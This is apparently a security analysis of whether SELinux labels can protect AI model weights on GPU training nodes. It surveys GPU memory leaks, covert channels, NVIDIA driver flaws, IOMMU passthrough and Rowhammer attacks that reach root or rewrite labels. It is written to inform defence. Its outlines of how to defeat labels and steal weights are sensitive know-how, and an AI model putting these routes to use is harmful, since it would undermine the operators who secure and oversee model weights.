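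Job B would need the two 32-bit handles that identify the object. A covert channel at one bit per second, a rate acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book, could deliver them in about a minute. Job B could then read the weights at the speed of GPU memory. This route needs no bug in the driver, because the driver is designed to let owners share objects at their discretion.

SELinux doesn't check each access to an ordinary mapped file either. It checks once, and the processor's page tables enforce the result from then on. That one check is about the right object because the file has its own label. A GPU buffer has no label, so SELinux can only check the device node's, which is the same for every buffer on the card.

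SELinux can check even less when data moves between devices. It has hooks on network sockets, but RDMA traffic does not go through a socket. When a program sets up a connection over InfiniBand, which many training clusters use, SELinux can check which partition of the network the program may use. The network card then moves data to and from GPU memory without further checks. A direct copy between two GPUs in one server involves no labeled object except the device nodes that the program opened at the start.

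### Data left in GPU memory

The Orange Book's object reuse clause covers the data a job leaves behind, and a system that did not meet this requirement could not earn any rating for its labels.

Early GPUs could leak data from one program to the next. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, found that neither NVIDIA's nor AMD's GPUs cleared memory before giving it to a new program, and recovered traces of web pages from it. Maurice, Neumann and colleagues (2014), in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, found that some configurations did clear the GPU's main memory, but only as a side effect of error correction.

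NVIDIA's published driver source now includes a scrubber that has the GPU overwrite memory after a program frees it. For main memory, satisfying the clause then depends on whether the scrubber runs on every path by which a page can pass from one job to another, including after a crash. A reviewer can check this in the source.

Clearing a GPU's main memory does not clear the smaller memories inside its compute units. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) examined one of these, local memory, a scratch area that the threads of a GPU program share. Their attack program declared local memory and copied out its contents without initializing it. On AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs, those contents included another process's data.

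On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attack recovered about 5.5 MB each time the victim ran a program on the GPU. For a language model with seven billion weights, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer accurately. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not find the leak on NVIDIA's GPUs. AMD responded by adding a mode that stops processes from running side by side and clears local memory between them, but an administrator has to turn it on.

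Some NVIDIA GPUs have also leaked leftover data. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Saß and Seifert (2024) found that some GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm did not initialize registers, the storage closest to the arithmetic units, before starting a new GPU program. They used the data left in the registers to reconstruct a language model's output. The attack is harder than LeftoverLocals because the hardware assigns each program's registers and the attacker has to piece the fragments together.

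Both leaks violate the object reuse clause, which has no exception for small remnants. Stealing a model's weights this way would be slow, because matrix code loads them into local memory and registers a small block at a time, and a thief would have to collect many blocks and work out where each belongs. Prompts and answers leak much faster because they are much shorter.

### Covert channels between jobs

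Clearing memory does not stop two jobs from communicating through the timing of shared hardware. Communicating this way requires a Trojan horse in the job with the secret and a receiver in a job that should not have the secret. The Orange Book's covert channel clauses describe this situation.

The simplest covert channel requires no knowledge of the hardware. CUDA lets any program check how much memory is free on its GPU. One job can allocate a large buffer to signal a 1 and free it to signal a 0, while another job monitors the amount of free memory. This is a storage channel, so the covert channel search required for class B2 should find it. If an allocation takes a few milliseconds, the channel exceeds the Orange Book's high-bandwidth threshold of 100 bits per second.

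Timing channels are much faster. In *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs*, Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh (2017) made two programs compete for caches, arithmetic units and memory on the same GPU. The receiving program timed its own operations and read the delays as bits. The channels carried more than 4 megabits per second without errors on three NVIDIA GPUs of the time.

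Putting the jobs on separate GPUs does not necessarily help if NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, joins them. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) built a channel between two programs on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs. The receiver ran on one GPU but used NVLink to access memory it had allocated on the sender's GPU. Those accesses went through that GPU's cache, so the two programs could compete for cache space. The channel carried about 4 megabytes per second.

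*NVBleed*, by Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025), used traffic on the NVLink connection itself. A sender signaled to a receiver by filling the link, which slowed the receiver's transfers. This channel carried over 70 kilobits per second with an error rate just under 5 percent. Programs could also read NVLink's performance counters, which leaked traffic patterns. Some leakage crossed between virtual machines on Google's cloud. The team proposed restricting access to the counters and giving programs a less precise clock.

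| Shared hardware | Reported rate | Time to leak a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Caches and compute units of one GPU | Over 4 megabits per second | About 23 days |
| Another GPU's cache, over NVLink | About 4 megabytes per second | About 3 days |
| Traffic on NVLink | Over 70 kilobits per second | About 3.6 years |

These are rates between cooperating test programs, and a busy server would probably lower them. But even the slowest would have to fall by a factor of 700 just to reach the Orange Book's threshold for high bandwidth. At the test rate, the slowest channel would deliver a 256-bit key in about four milliseconds.

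The cache and link channels are timing channels, so developers must find and measure them only at class B3 and above. University researchers have done much of this work for GPUs by reverse engineering caches that NVIDIA does not document.

### One job per GPU, clearing and MIG

Running one job at a time on each GPU closes the channels inside the card that jobs running side by side could use to leak information to each other. It also makes relabeling meaningful, because the administrator can end the old processes, clear the memory, reset the GPU and relabel its device nodes before a job with a different label starts. The administrator also has to clear local memory and registers, because the next job could otherwise read them.

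Separate GPUs in the same server still share NVLink. If a job cannot open another job's GPU, it cannot allocate memory there. This restriction blocks the cache attack on the DGX-1 but does not reliably block attacks on NVLink traffic. To block those as well, all the GPUs on a set of connected links must run jobs with the same label, and in most training servers that means every GPU in the machine.

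A large training run loses little by this, since it fills whole servers for weeks anyway. Small jobs such as evaluations lose more, because they may need only part of one GPU. For these, NVIDIA offers Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a data center GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own compute units and its own share of the memory and main cache. A program in one instance therefore cannot slow a program in another by filling that cache, as it could on an undivided GPU.

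MIG also gives SELinux a capability node to label for each instance. To use an instance, a program must open its node in /dev/nvidia-caps, and the driver accepts the open descriptor as proof of permission. The program needs only read access, so an administrator could label one instance's node (3, {A}) and another's (3, {B}), and the ordinary read rule would keep each job to its own instance without any exemption. The exemption for the shared nodes would remain, because programs still need those too.

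Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that MIG left one cache undivided, the last-level translation lookaside buffer, which holds recent address translations for the whole GPU. Two programs in separate instances used it to communicate at tens of kilobits per second. That is far slower than the channels on an undivided GPU, and a terabyte would take years to send, but it is still more than a hundred times the threshold for a high-bandwidth channel.

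MIG thus mostly meets the object reuse clause for main memory but does not meet the covert channel clauses. It suits small jobs with different labels, provided nobody suspects their code of containing a Trojan horse. All the instances share one kernel driver and the same GSP firmware, so a flaw in either could break the separation between them.

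## Can flaws in the driver defeat the labels?

A flaw in the driver can let a program tamper with SELinux, which is worse than mixing up two jobs on a GPU. Because the driver shares the kernel's memory, a program that makes it write to the wrong address can change the data SELinux uses to make decisions. Whether SELinux is tamperproof on a GPU node therefore depends on all the driver code that an ordinary program can reach through ioctls. Researchers have already used flaws in that code to read and write kernel memory at will.

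### Why one write to kernel memory is enough

The kernel keeps a credentials record for each process. The record holds the user ID and any special privileges, and points to a 32-bit number that stands for the process's SELinux label. The label table and the loaded policy are also in kernel memory. The table translates the number into the full label, and the policy determines what a process with that label may do. The kernel keeps a similar number for every file in use.

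For example, the researcher's shell at (2, {weights}) may not read the weights file at (3, {weights}). If a flaw lets the shell replace its own label number with the one for (3, {weights}), a change of four bytes, its next attempt to read the file succeeds. SELinux still compares the two labels, but the shell's label is now false. Once the weights are in its memory, the shell can restore its old label and write them to the researcher's home directory. SELinux normally logs only the accesses it refuses, so its log would show nothing unusual.

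The process's label is only one of the possible targets:

| What the write changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| A process's label number | The process gets the access rights of another label |
| A file's label number in memory | Programs at lower levels can read the file |
| The loaded policy | A rule changes for every process on the machine |
| The enforcement switch, which most distributions include | SELinux logs violations but no longer blocks them |

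Under a mandatory policy, root's programs have labels too, and a strict policy limits what they can do, so becoming root does not necessarily defeat the labels. But a program that can write anywhere in kernel memory can change its label as well as its user ID.

Linux makes some kernel data read-only after startup. It can't do this for process labels, because they have to change when one program starts another under a different label. Read-only memory is also a weak defense against an attacker who can write anywhere else in the kernel, since the page tables that make it read-only are also stored in memory.

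A flaw that lets a thief read kernel memory but not write to it may be enough. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory that the kernel can read, so on a node that has just loaded a model, such a flaw could reveal some of the weights or the key that decrypts them.

### The two flaws that Quarkslab found

In 2025, Quarkslab reported two flaws in NVIDIA's open kernel modules that an unprivileged process could trigger. The first, CVE-2025-23300, was a missing check. When a program asks nvidia-uvm.ko to map a block of memory into its GPU address range, the driver looks up the GPU that the block belongs to. One kind of block belongs to no GPU, and the driver did not check for it. The driver then dereferenced a null pointer, and the kernel killed the process.

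On its own, this flaw could only have crashed the driver, but a second one, CVE-2025-23280, made it much more serious. The second flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that the driver went on using memory the kernel had already released. During many operations, the driver keeps a temporary record in the process's kernel stack and links it into a structure that all processes share. If the kernel kills the process partway through, the stack's memory is freed but the link remains. Quarkslab used the crash from the first flaw to get a process killed this way, then used the leftover link to read and write kernel memory. Its test program overwrote its own credentials and opened a root shell.

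The test machine ran Ubuntu, which does not use SELinux by default, so Quarkslab did not demonstrate changing a label. But a program with the same access on an SELinux machine could have changed one. Filtering ioctls by number would not have prevented the attack, because CUDA uses the same mapping command to give programs ordinary GPU memory.

The attack would be harder on a training node. Quarkslab ran it on a laptop and relied partly on the driver for the laptop's webcam, which a server would not have. The attack also needed precise timing, and Quarkslab expected it to fail most of the time on a machine under constant heavy load. The crash left most of the NVIDIA driver unusable, so an operator would soon notice that jobs had stopped. But by then the attacker would control the kernel and could copy a weights file from disk without a working GPU.

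NVIDIA fixed the first flaw by adding the missing check. For the second, it wrote a new function that stores the temporary record more safely, but Quarkslab saw it used in only one place. Many other operations still kept their records on the stack and might be open to the same attack if someone found another way to crash them, though Quarkslab had not tested this.

### What NVIDIA's security bulletins show

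NVIDIA fixed both flaws in its October 2025 driver update. heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* counted nine flaws fixed in that update, five of them rated "high". Another update followed in January 2026, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026). TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 flaws fixed in the May 2026 update, while Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counted 15. The worst was another use-after-free, which MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* places in the Linux driver.

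In its next bulletin, on September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws, 98 of them in the display driver, as Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reported. Some were in the firmware and others were in the kernel part of the driver. The most severe was in the Linux manager for vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

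| Bulletin | Flaws | Worst severity score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 14 or 15 | 8.8 |
| September 2026 | 114 | 9.9 |
| December 2026 | 1 | 8.8 |

These totals cover Windows as well as Linux, and some of the flaws can only crash the machine. The totals also depend on how hard people search, so the sevenfold increase between May and September does not mean the driver became seven times worse. A long list may be good news, because NVIDIA has fixed everything on it, but it also shows how many flaws remained in a driver that NVIDIA had already patched several times.

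The severity scores can mislead the operator of a training node. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24194* (2026) scores one of the May flaws at 7.8. That flaw lets a local user with few privileges read data, change it and disrupt the system. The score would be higher if an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network. On a training node, though, the attacker may well already have local access through a Trojan horse in a training job.

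An air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, makes little difference here. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company with GPUs at a financial customer's air-gapped site asked whether it had to install the May update, since the flaw was only local. The company could perhaps wait if everyone who can run code there already has access to all the data, but an organization that relies on labels to separate jobs could not, because malicious code can arrive inside a library that someone carries across the gap. OSG (2026), a consortium that supports shared research computing, sent its member sites a high-severity notice about the same update and singled out the Linux driver flaws as the most relevant.

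### Flaws that leave kernel memory intact

Some flaws break the driver's own access control without corrupting the kernel's data. Debian's *CVE-2026-24190* describes one from May that gave users improper access to GPU resources. Since GPU buffers have no labels, SELinux won't catch a failure in the driver's check.

The December bulletin describes a flaw of this kind. Schock (2026) reports in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* that the driver checked permissions incorrectly, so an unprivileged user with access to the GPU's device nodes could alter read-only memory shared with the host. Suppose a job at s3 shares read-only memory with a program at s0. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow the job to read this memory, but if it can also write there, it can pass secrets to the lower level while every label in the kernel remains correct.

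NVIDIA credited the discovery to Eric Daniels of Modal, which rents out GPU computing. Such companies have a strong reason to look for these flaws because they run code from many customers who do not trust each other. Schock also mentions NvRoot and ForgePtr, two flaws in the open modules that researchers had published in November.

Permission flaws are hard to find by fuzzing, the usual automated method for testing drivers. A fuzzer sends a driver many altered requests and watches for crashes or memory errors. A missing permission check causes neither, since the driver carries out a request it should have refused. To find one, the fuzzer also needs a description of who should have access to what.

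NVIDIA's driver is hard to fuzz, even for memory errors, because it accepts many commands only for objects that a program has already created, so random requests mostly fail. Quarkslab found its two flaws while probing the memory commands by hand. Better fuzzers would find more such flaws, but some could remain even after a fuzzer stops finding crashes. Anderson made the same objection in 1972 to treating failed break-in attempts as evidence of security.

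### Do attackers really use GPU drivers?

Researchers found most of the NVIDIA flaws above, and heise online knew of no attacks when the October 2025 update appeared. The best evidence of real attacks comes from phones. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, by Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, cites Google's figures showing that four of the nine Android privilege-escalation zero-days recorded in 2023 were in GPU drivers. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before a fix is available, and privilege escalation means gaining rights that a program should not have.

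Nine cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and phones use drivers from other vendors, such as Arm and Qualcomm. But a CUDA job under a strict SELinux policy on a training node is in much the same position as an Android app. Android confines apps with SELinux yet lets most of them use the GPU, so the GPU driver is one of the few large pieces of kernel code an app can reach. Tightening the rest of the policy makes the driver more attractive to an attacker.

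Removing the GPU driver would not make Linux tamperproof. OpenSec's *NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362)* (2026) describes a flaw in the kernel's server for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. For twelve years, anyone who could connect to the server could corrupt kernel memory without an account on the machine, which makes the flaw worse than most of NVIDIA's. However, an administrator can turn off the NFS server because a training node doesn't need it, while the GPU driver has to stay and every GPU job must be able to use it.

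### Backdoors and signatures

A vendor's employee, or an intruder in the vendor's network, could also put a flaw in the driver on purpose. Metzger and colleagues consider an attacker who adds malicious code to a GPU driver's source or compromises the system that builds it. They sketch a two-line backdoor for FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, that finds the calling process and changes its user ID to root's. The driver would run these lines only when it received an ioctl with values that normal programs never send, so ordinary testing would not trigger them.

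On Linux, a driver can also access the credentials of the process that calls it, so a backdoor of similar size could change an SELinux label without exploiting a memory error. Metzger and colleagues designed their example for a kernel in which hardware checks every pointer, and it works there because system-call code can legitimately access the caller's credentials. They conclude that the driver should not run in the kernel.

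A careful attacker would probably leave out a check rather than do anything so obvious. The first flaw Quarkslab found was a missing check. Nothing suggests that it was deliberate, but a deliberate omission could look exactly the same. The VAX team had a chance to catch this kind of sabotage in its reviews, but the operator of a training node receives a new release of a million-line driver every few months and has to trust the vendor's review.

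Module signing addresses a different problem. A valid signature shows that the holder of a trusted key signed the module and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an attacker from replacing the driver on its way to the node, but if the attacker changed the source or the build before signing, the vendor or distributor would sign the backdoor with the rest of the driver. Metzger and colleagues call Windows's combination of driver signing and automated code analysis a "low hurdle" for attackers.

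A signature also remains valid after someone discovers a flaw in the module. An attacker who already has permission to load modules might load an old signed release with a known flaw, if it is compatible with the running kernel. An administrator can prevent this by blocking old versions or by forbidding all module loading once the node has started. The second option is simpler, but every driver update then requires a reboot.

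### How much does patching help?

NVIDIA fixes the flaws that researchers report, so an attacker who knows only fixed flaws will fail on an up-to-date node. The protection depends on how long each flaw stays unpatched.

Quarkslab reported its flaws on June 18, 2025. In July, NVIDIA replied that it could not reproduce them. In August, it asked Quarkslab to delay publication until mid-January 2026, by which time it planned to have fixes. Quarkslab refused but extended its original September deadline by 30 days. NVIDIA released the fixes on October 9, 113 days after the report.

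The fix then has to reach the node. NVIDIA dated its bulletin May 19, 2026, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). Eight days later, Ubuntu still listed its packages for the 535, 570, 580 and 590 driver series as "Needs evaluation" for the permission flaw. An administrator can avoid this delay by installing the driver directly from NVIDIA, but loses the distribution's testing and central signing.

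During that time, attackers can use the patch to find the flaws it fixes, then look for nodes that still run the old version. LevelBlue, a security company, located the fixes for particular flaws by comparing the driver's compiled code before and after the May update.

Schock points out that a newly installed fix takes effect only after the administrator reloads the kernel module or restarts the machine. Before reloading the module, the administrator has to stop every program that uses the GPU. A large training run usually needs all its nodes at once, so the run has to save a checkpoint, stop, and resume after the update.

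If a driver update stops a cluster of 10,000 GPUs for an hour and a GPU-hour costs $2, the lost time is worth $20,000. Five such stops a year would take up less than 0.1 percent of the cluster's time. Testing is probably a greater obstacle than the lost time, because the kernel modules, firmware and libraries have to change together, and a new release could slow the run or make it crash. An organization that protects valuable weights could still test an urgent update on a few nodes and install it everywhere within days.

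Even perfect patching removes only the flaws that NVIDIA knows about. A node with every available update on September 29, 2026 still had all the Linux driver flaws that NVIDIA disclosed the next day. A node that installed those fixes immediately still had the permission flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in December. Anyone who had found one of these flaws earlier could have used it on a fully patched machine.

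Patching also does not repair a kernel that an attacker has already altered. Reloading the driver leaves a changed SELinux policy in memory. Restarting the machine clears it, but an attacker who controlled the kernel could also have changed files on disk, including their stored labels. An administrator who suspects such an attack has to reinstall the node from a trusted copy and assume that any weights the node could read are no longer secret.

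## Does an IOMMU contain the GPU?

The driver also takes input from the GPU, which writes messages into host memory by DMA. A program that controls the GPU's transfers can attack the kernel this way even if the driver handles every ioctl correctly. The IOMMU limits which host memory a GPU can access, but many training nodes run it in a mode that removes this limit, and even the strictest setting must let the GPU access the driver's own buffers. In 2026, researchers used those buffers to get a root shell from an ordinary CUDA program.

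### How the IOMMU checks a transfer

Without an IOMMU, a device names a physical memory address and the transfer goes there. With one, the device uses addresses that the kernel has made up for it, and the IOMMU translates them:

1. The driver asks the kernel to make some host memory available to the GPU. The kernel picks a range of device addresses and links them to the physical pages in the GPU's IOMMU table, with permission to read, write or both.
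2. The GPU sends a request for a device address over PCIe, the connection between a server's processors and its devices. The request carries a number that identifies the sender.
3. The IOMMU looks up the address in that sender's table. It either forwards the request with the physical address filled in or blocks it and reports a fault.
4. When the driver no longer needs the memory, the kernel removes the entries and tells the IOMMU to discard any cached copies.

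The smallest unit of memory an IOMMU can expose to a device is usually a page of 4,096 bytes. If a driver shares a 256-byte message, the device can also reach the other 3,840 bytes on the page, whatever they hold. Linux often delays revoking access to save time, so a device may keep its access for some milliseconds after the kernel has given the page to another process. An administrator can choose a slower, strict mode that avoids this delay.

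The IOMMU does not check labels, and it normally has one table for the whole GPU. Suppose jobs labeled (3, {A}) and (3, {B}) share a GPU, and each has given it access to some host memory. Both jobs' pages are in the same IOMMU table, so if a wrong entry in the GPU's own page tables points job B to job A's pages, the IOMMU will let job B's code read them. Honeywell's SCOMP was stricter because its descriptors applied to particular processes.

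An IOMMU also does nothing for the memory on the card, where the weights are during training.

### Passthrough mode

Translation takes time because the kernel has to update tables whenever a driver maps or unmaps memory, and the IOMMU has to read those tables from memory when a translation is missing from its cache. Linux therefore has a passthrough mode, which an administrator selects with the boot option `iommu=pt`. In this mode, the kernel gives each device that the host itself uses a fixed translation in which every device address equals the physical address.

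In IOMMU passthrough mode, a GPU can read and write all of host memory, including SELinux's tables, just as it could on a machine without an IOMMU. This mode is different from GPU passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a GPU. The IOMMU still confines devices that the administrator has assigned to virtual machines. A security audit that checks only whether the IOMMU is on would therefore pass a node whose GPUs have unrestricted access to host memory.

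Vendors' advice is mixed. Lin and colleagues cite guidance from NVIDIA and AMD in favor of enabling the IOMMU. But NVIDIA has long documented that GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, requires every device to see the same physical addresses, so an administrator has to turn the IOMMU off or use passthrough mode. AMD has likewise recommended passthrough mode for servers with several of its GPUs. Some machines' firmware also ships with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

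### Traffic between devices

Even a translating IOMMU checks only the traffic that reaches it. It sits where PCIe meets the processor and memory. In a training server, a GPU and a network card often share a PCIe switch, which can send a request from one straight to the other without going through the IOMMU. Traffic between GPUs over NVLink, which does not use PCIe, also bypasses the IOMMU.

A hostile GPU could in principle use this route to write to a neighboring device's memory or control registers. If it could make a network card or disk controller start a transfer, the IOMMU would check that transfer against that device's table, which may allow access to pages that the GPU's table does not.

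PCIe has a remedy called Access Control Services (ACS). With ACS redirection on, the switch sends traffic between devices up to the processor, where the IOMMU can check it, and the approved traffic comes back down. NVIDIA has long told operators of servers without virtual machines to turn ACS off on their PCIe switches, because the detour can greatly reduce performance or even make a job hang. This advice appears in its documentation for NCCL, the library that most training jobs use to exchange data between GPUs.

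The slowdown can be estimated for a switch with two GPUs and two network cards, where each network card can send 50 GB per second. The switch's link to the processor carries about 63 GB per second in each direction. If both cards send data from GPU memory at full speed, 100 GB per second has to go up that link, so they get less than two-thirds of full speed. If they also receive at full speed, the demand doubles and they get less than a third. This would probably slow a large training run considerably.

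| Setting | What a hostile GPU can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU off, or in passthrough mode | All host memory, and devices on the same switch | Little or none |
| Translation on, ACS off | Host pages mapped for the GPU, and devices on the same switch | Mapping work; may be incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA |
| Translation on, ACS on | Only what the kernel has mapped for the GPU | The above, plus slower traffic between devices |

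The option in the first row is the natural choice for speed, but it gives the GPU as much power over the labels as the kernel has. An operator who relies on labels needs the option in the last row, which would reduce speed least on nodes that run small jobs and seldom move data between servers.

### Early attacks from devices

In *Understanding the Security of Discrete GPUs*, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) attacked the host from an NVIDIA GPU. One attack subverted the GPU driver in the kernel, and another replaced microcode, the low-level program of a small processor on the card. They obtained full access to the host's physical memory and could bypass the IOMMU under some circumstances. Their main concern was malware that hides on the GPU, which security software on the host does not scan.

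An ordinary user can't alter a kernel driver or a GPU's microcode, so these attacks were mostly useful to an attacker who had already broken into the system. Newer GPUs also check the signature on their main firmware, which has made attacks through microcode harder.

In *Thunderclap*, Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues (2019) showed that a device could take over a machine without bypassing the IOMMU. They built a device from programmable hardware that behaved like an ordinary network card. The operating system loaded its usual network driver and mapped some memory for the card. On some systems, this memory held network packets and also pointers to functions that the kernel would later call. By changing such a pointer, the device could run code of its choice in the kernel.

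A device can bypass the IOMMU on Linux. PCIe lets a device request an address translation once, store it, and mark later requests as already translated. The IOMMU forwards marked requests without checking them, so a malicious device can mark a request for any address. Linux developers responded by turning the feature off for devices in external ports, but Linux may still allow it for a GPU inside a server.

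Thunderclap's attacker had to plug custom hardware into the victim's machine. A data center can keep such attackers out with locks and guards. The danger would be much greater if a program could turn the GPU already in the server into a hostile device.

### From a flipped bit to control of the GPU

Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips, made this possible. The chips store each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. If a program accesses the same rows many thousands of times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighboring rows and some bits flip, which changes memory that the program has no permission to write. Researchers have known about this weakness in computers' main memory since 2014.

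*GPUHammer* (2025) extended the Rowhammer attack to NVIDIA GPUs. It produced only eight bit flips, on a single RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The flips could ruin a neural network's accuracy by corrupting its weights, but they hit data more or less at random.

Three teams then independently found a better target, the page tables in the GPU's memory. A flipped bit there can change which memory one of the attacker's addresses maps to. If the address now maps to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table to gain access to any page on the card. Page table entries can also point to host memory, so the attacker can direct the GPU's transfers there too.

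The consequences for other jobs on the card are serious even if the IOMMU blocks every access to the host. In Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach attack, an unprivileged program read model weights from a running language model server. It also recovered a secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, although each key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. By changing one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, it reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent.

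The attacking program only had to take turns with the victim on the same GPU, so on a labeled system, a job at (2, {evaluation}) could read the memory of a job at (3, {weights}). Giving each GPU to one job at a time would protect the weights from this part of the attack, but not the host, because an attacker with sole use of a GPU can still attack the kernel.

### Why the IOMMU did not stop GPUBreach

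The driver allocates buffers in host memory where the GPU writes messages, including replies from the GSP, page fault reports and flags that mark work as finished. The kernel has to map these buffers for the GPU because the driver could not work without them.

By design, only trusted parts of the GPU write to these buffers, mainly the GSP and the memory management unit. The driver relies on this and uses numbers from the buffers as copy lengths, loop limits or array indexes without checking that they are in range. If a number is too large, the driver accesses other kernel data past the end of its own buffer.

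A program that controls the GPU's page tables can write to the same buffers. The IOMMU cannot distinguish these writes from the GPU's other writes, because it identifies only the GPU as the source of a request, not the part of the GPU or the job that caused it. The IOMMU worked correctly throughout the attack, because every transfer went to a page that the kernel had mapped for the GPU. The driver then did the damage with the kernel's full privileges.

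Lin and colleagues used one unchecked number to write to kernel addresses of their choice, and changed their program's user ID to root's. Such writes would also be enough to change an SELinux label. They found dozens of places where the driver trusted values that the GPU had written. In some of them, NVIDIA's programmers had written a check, but only as a debugging aid that the build process removes from released drivers.

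The driver's trust in return values probably dates from before the GSP, when one routine in the kernel module could normally rely on what another returned. Once the GSP took over, those values became messages from a device, and the driver should have started treating them as untrusted.

Besides the bit flip, the attack requires knowing the kernel's address, which Linux randomizes at startup. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could learn this address through a separate leak, of which researchers have published several. The attack also corrupts the GPU's message queue, so the GPU needs a reset afterwards, but the kernel keeps running.

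### GeForge and GDDRHammer

The other two attacks reached host memory more directly. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, gained access to all of the host's memory from an unprivileged CUDA program, in about 63 seconds on average after finding a usable bit. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, did much the same on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and opened a root shell. Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, as Schneier on Security reported. They would presumably also work with the IOMMU in passthrough mode, which leaves host memory equally open.

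| Attack | Card | Bit flips found | IOMMU during the attack on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | About 1,000 per gigabyte tested, averaged over 16 cards | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Over 1,100 | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 34 in six memory banks, nine of them usable | On |

The IOMMU is worth having because it forces an attacker to find a flaw in the driver as well as one in the memory, and driver flaws are fixable. On a node with the IOMMU off, even a perfect driver would not help, because the GPU can write to the label table without involving the driver.

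Hu and colleagues also gave the best evidence of how common the weakness is. They tested 25 cards and found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, but on none of eight cards from the next generation, Ada. The affected A6000s ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so an operator cannot judge a fleet by testing one card.

GPUBreach relied on managed memory to get page tables next to the attacker's data, and Lin and colleagues suggested that an operator could hinder the attack by disabling managed memory. Hu and colleagues achieved the same placement with ordinary GPU memory, so their attack would still work with managed memory disabled.

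### Are training GPUs affected?

Nobody has shown these bit flips on the GPUs that companies use for large training runs. The vulnerable cards have GDDR6 memory, while training GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has error correction built into its chips. According to the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' *GPU Memory Exploits*, this correction probably hides single flipped bits, but patterns that flip several bits at once might get past it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments that produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2, an older version of HBM.

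The three attacks also assumed that the GPU's optional error correction was off. That was realistic for the A6000, where it is off by default because it takes 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out cards with it off. When Hu and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA advised turning error correction on.

In August 2026, *GPUThor*, from the same University of Toronto group as GPUBreach, showed that turning on error correction is not a sufficient defense. It describes a hammering pattern that flips between 500 and 23,500 times as many bits as earlier GPU attacks. The error correction on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a block of memory and detect two, but three or more can go unnoticed. GPUThor flipped enough bits to escalate privileges with error correction on.

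Press accounts differ on which cards GPUThor can exploit. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that it opens a root shell on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) mentions a root shell only on the A6000. All four cards use GDDR6, so the result does not extend to HBM, but it weakens the argument that error correction will keep training GPUs safe.

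The flaws in the driver extend to training GPUs, because those GPUs use the same driver. Lin and colleagues found that their attack on the kernel worked with driver versions from 545 to 580 and did not depend on the GPU model. They confirmed this on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a data center card. Neither card produced real bit flips, so they simulated the one the attack needed.

On an H100, an attacker would need some other way to take control of the GPU's transfers. A flaw in the GSP's firmware might provide one, and some of the flaws NVIDIA disclosed in September 2026 were in firmware. A driver bug that let a job write its own GPU page tables would also work. No one has published such an attack on an HBM card using the GPUBreach flaws, so the risk to a training node is plausible but unproven.

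A company may also copy a finished model's weights from its training nodes to cheaper GPUs with GDDR6 memory for serving, and a thief would prefer to attack those. The labels on the training cluster would be of little use if the serving machine's GPU could rewrite the labels there.

### Fixing the driver or the memory

Lin and colleagues propose that the driver treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted. The driver would copy each value into memory that the GPU cannot reach, then check and use the copy. Copying first prevents a hostile GPU from changing a value in a shared buffer after the driver has checked it. These checks should take little time, since messages from the GSP are rare compared with the work that the GPU does on its own. Finding every place that needs a check is harder. Lin and colleagues found dozens by reading the code by hand.

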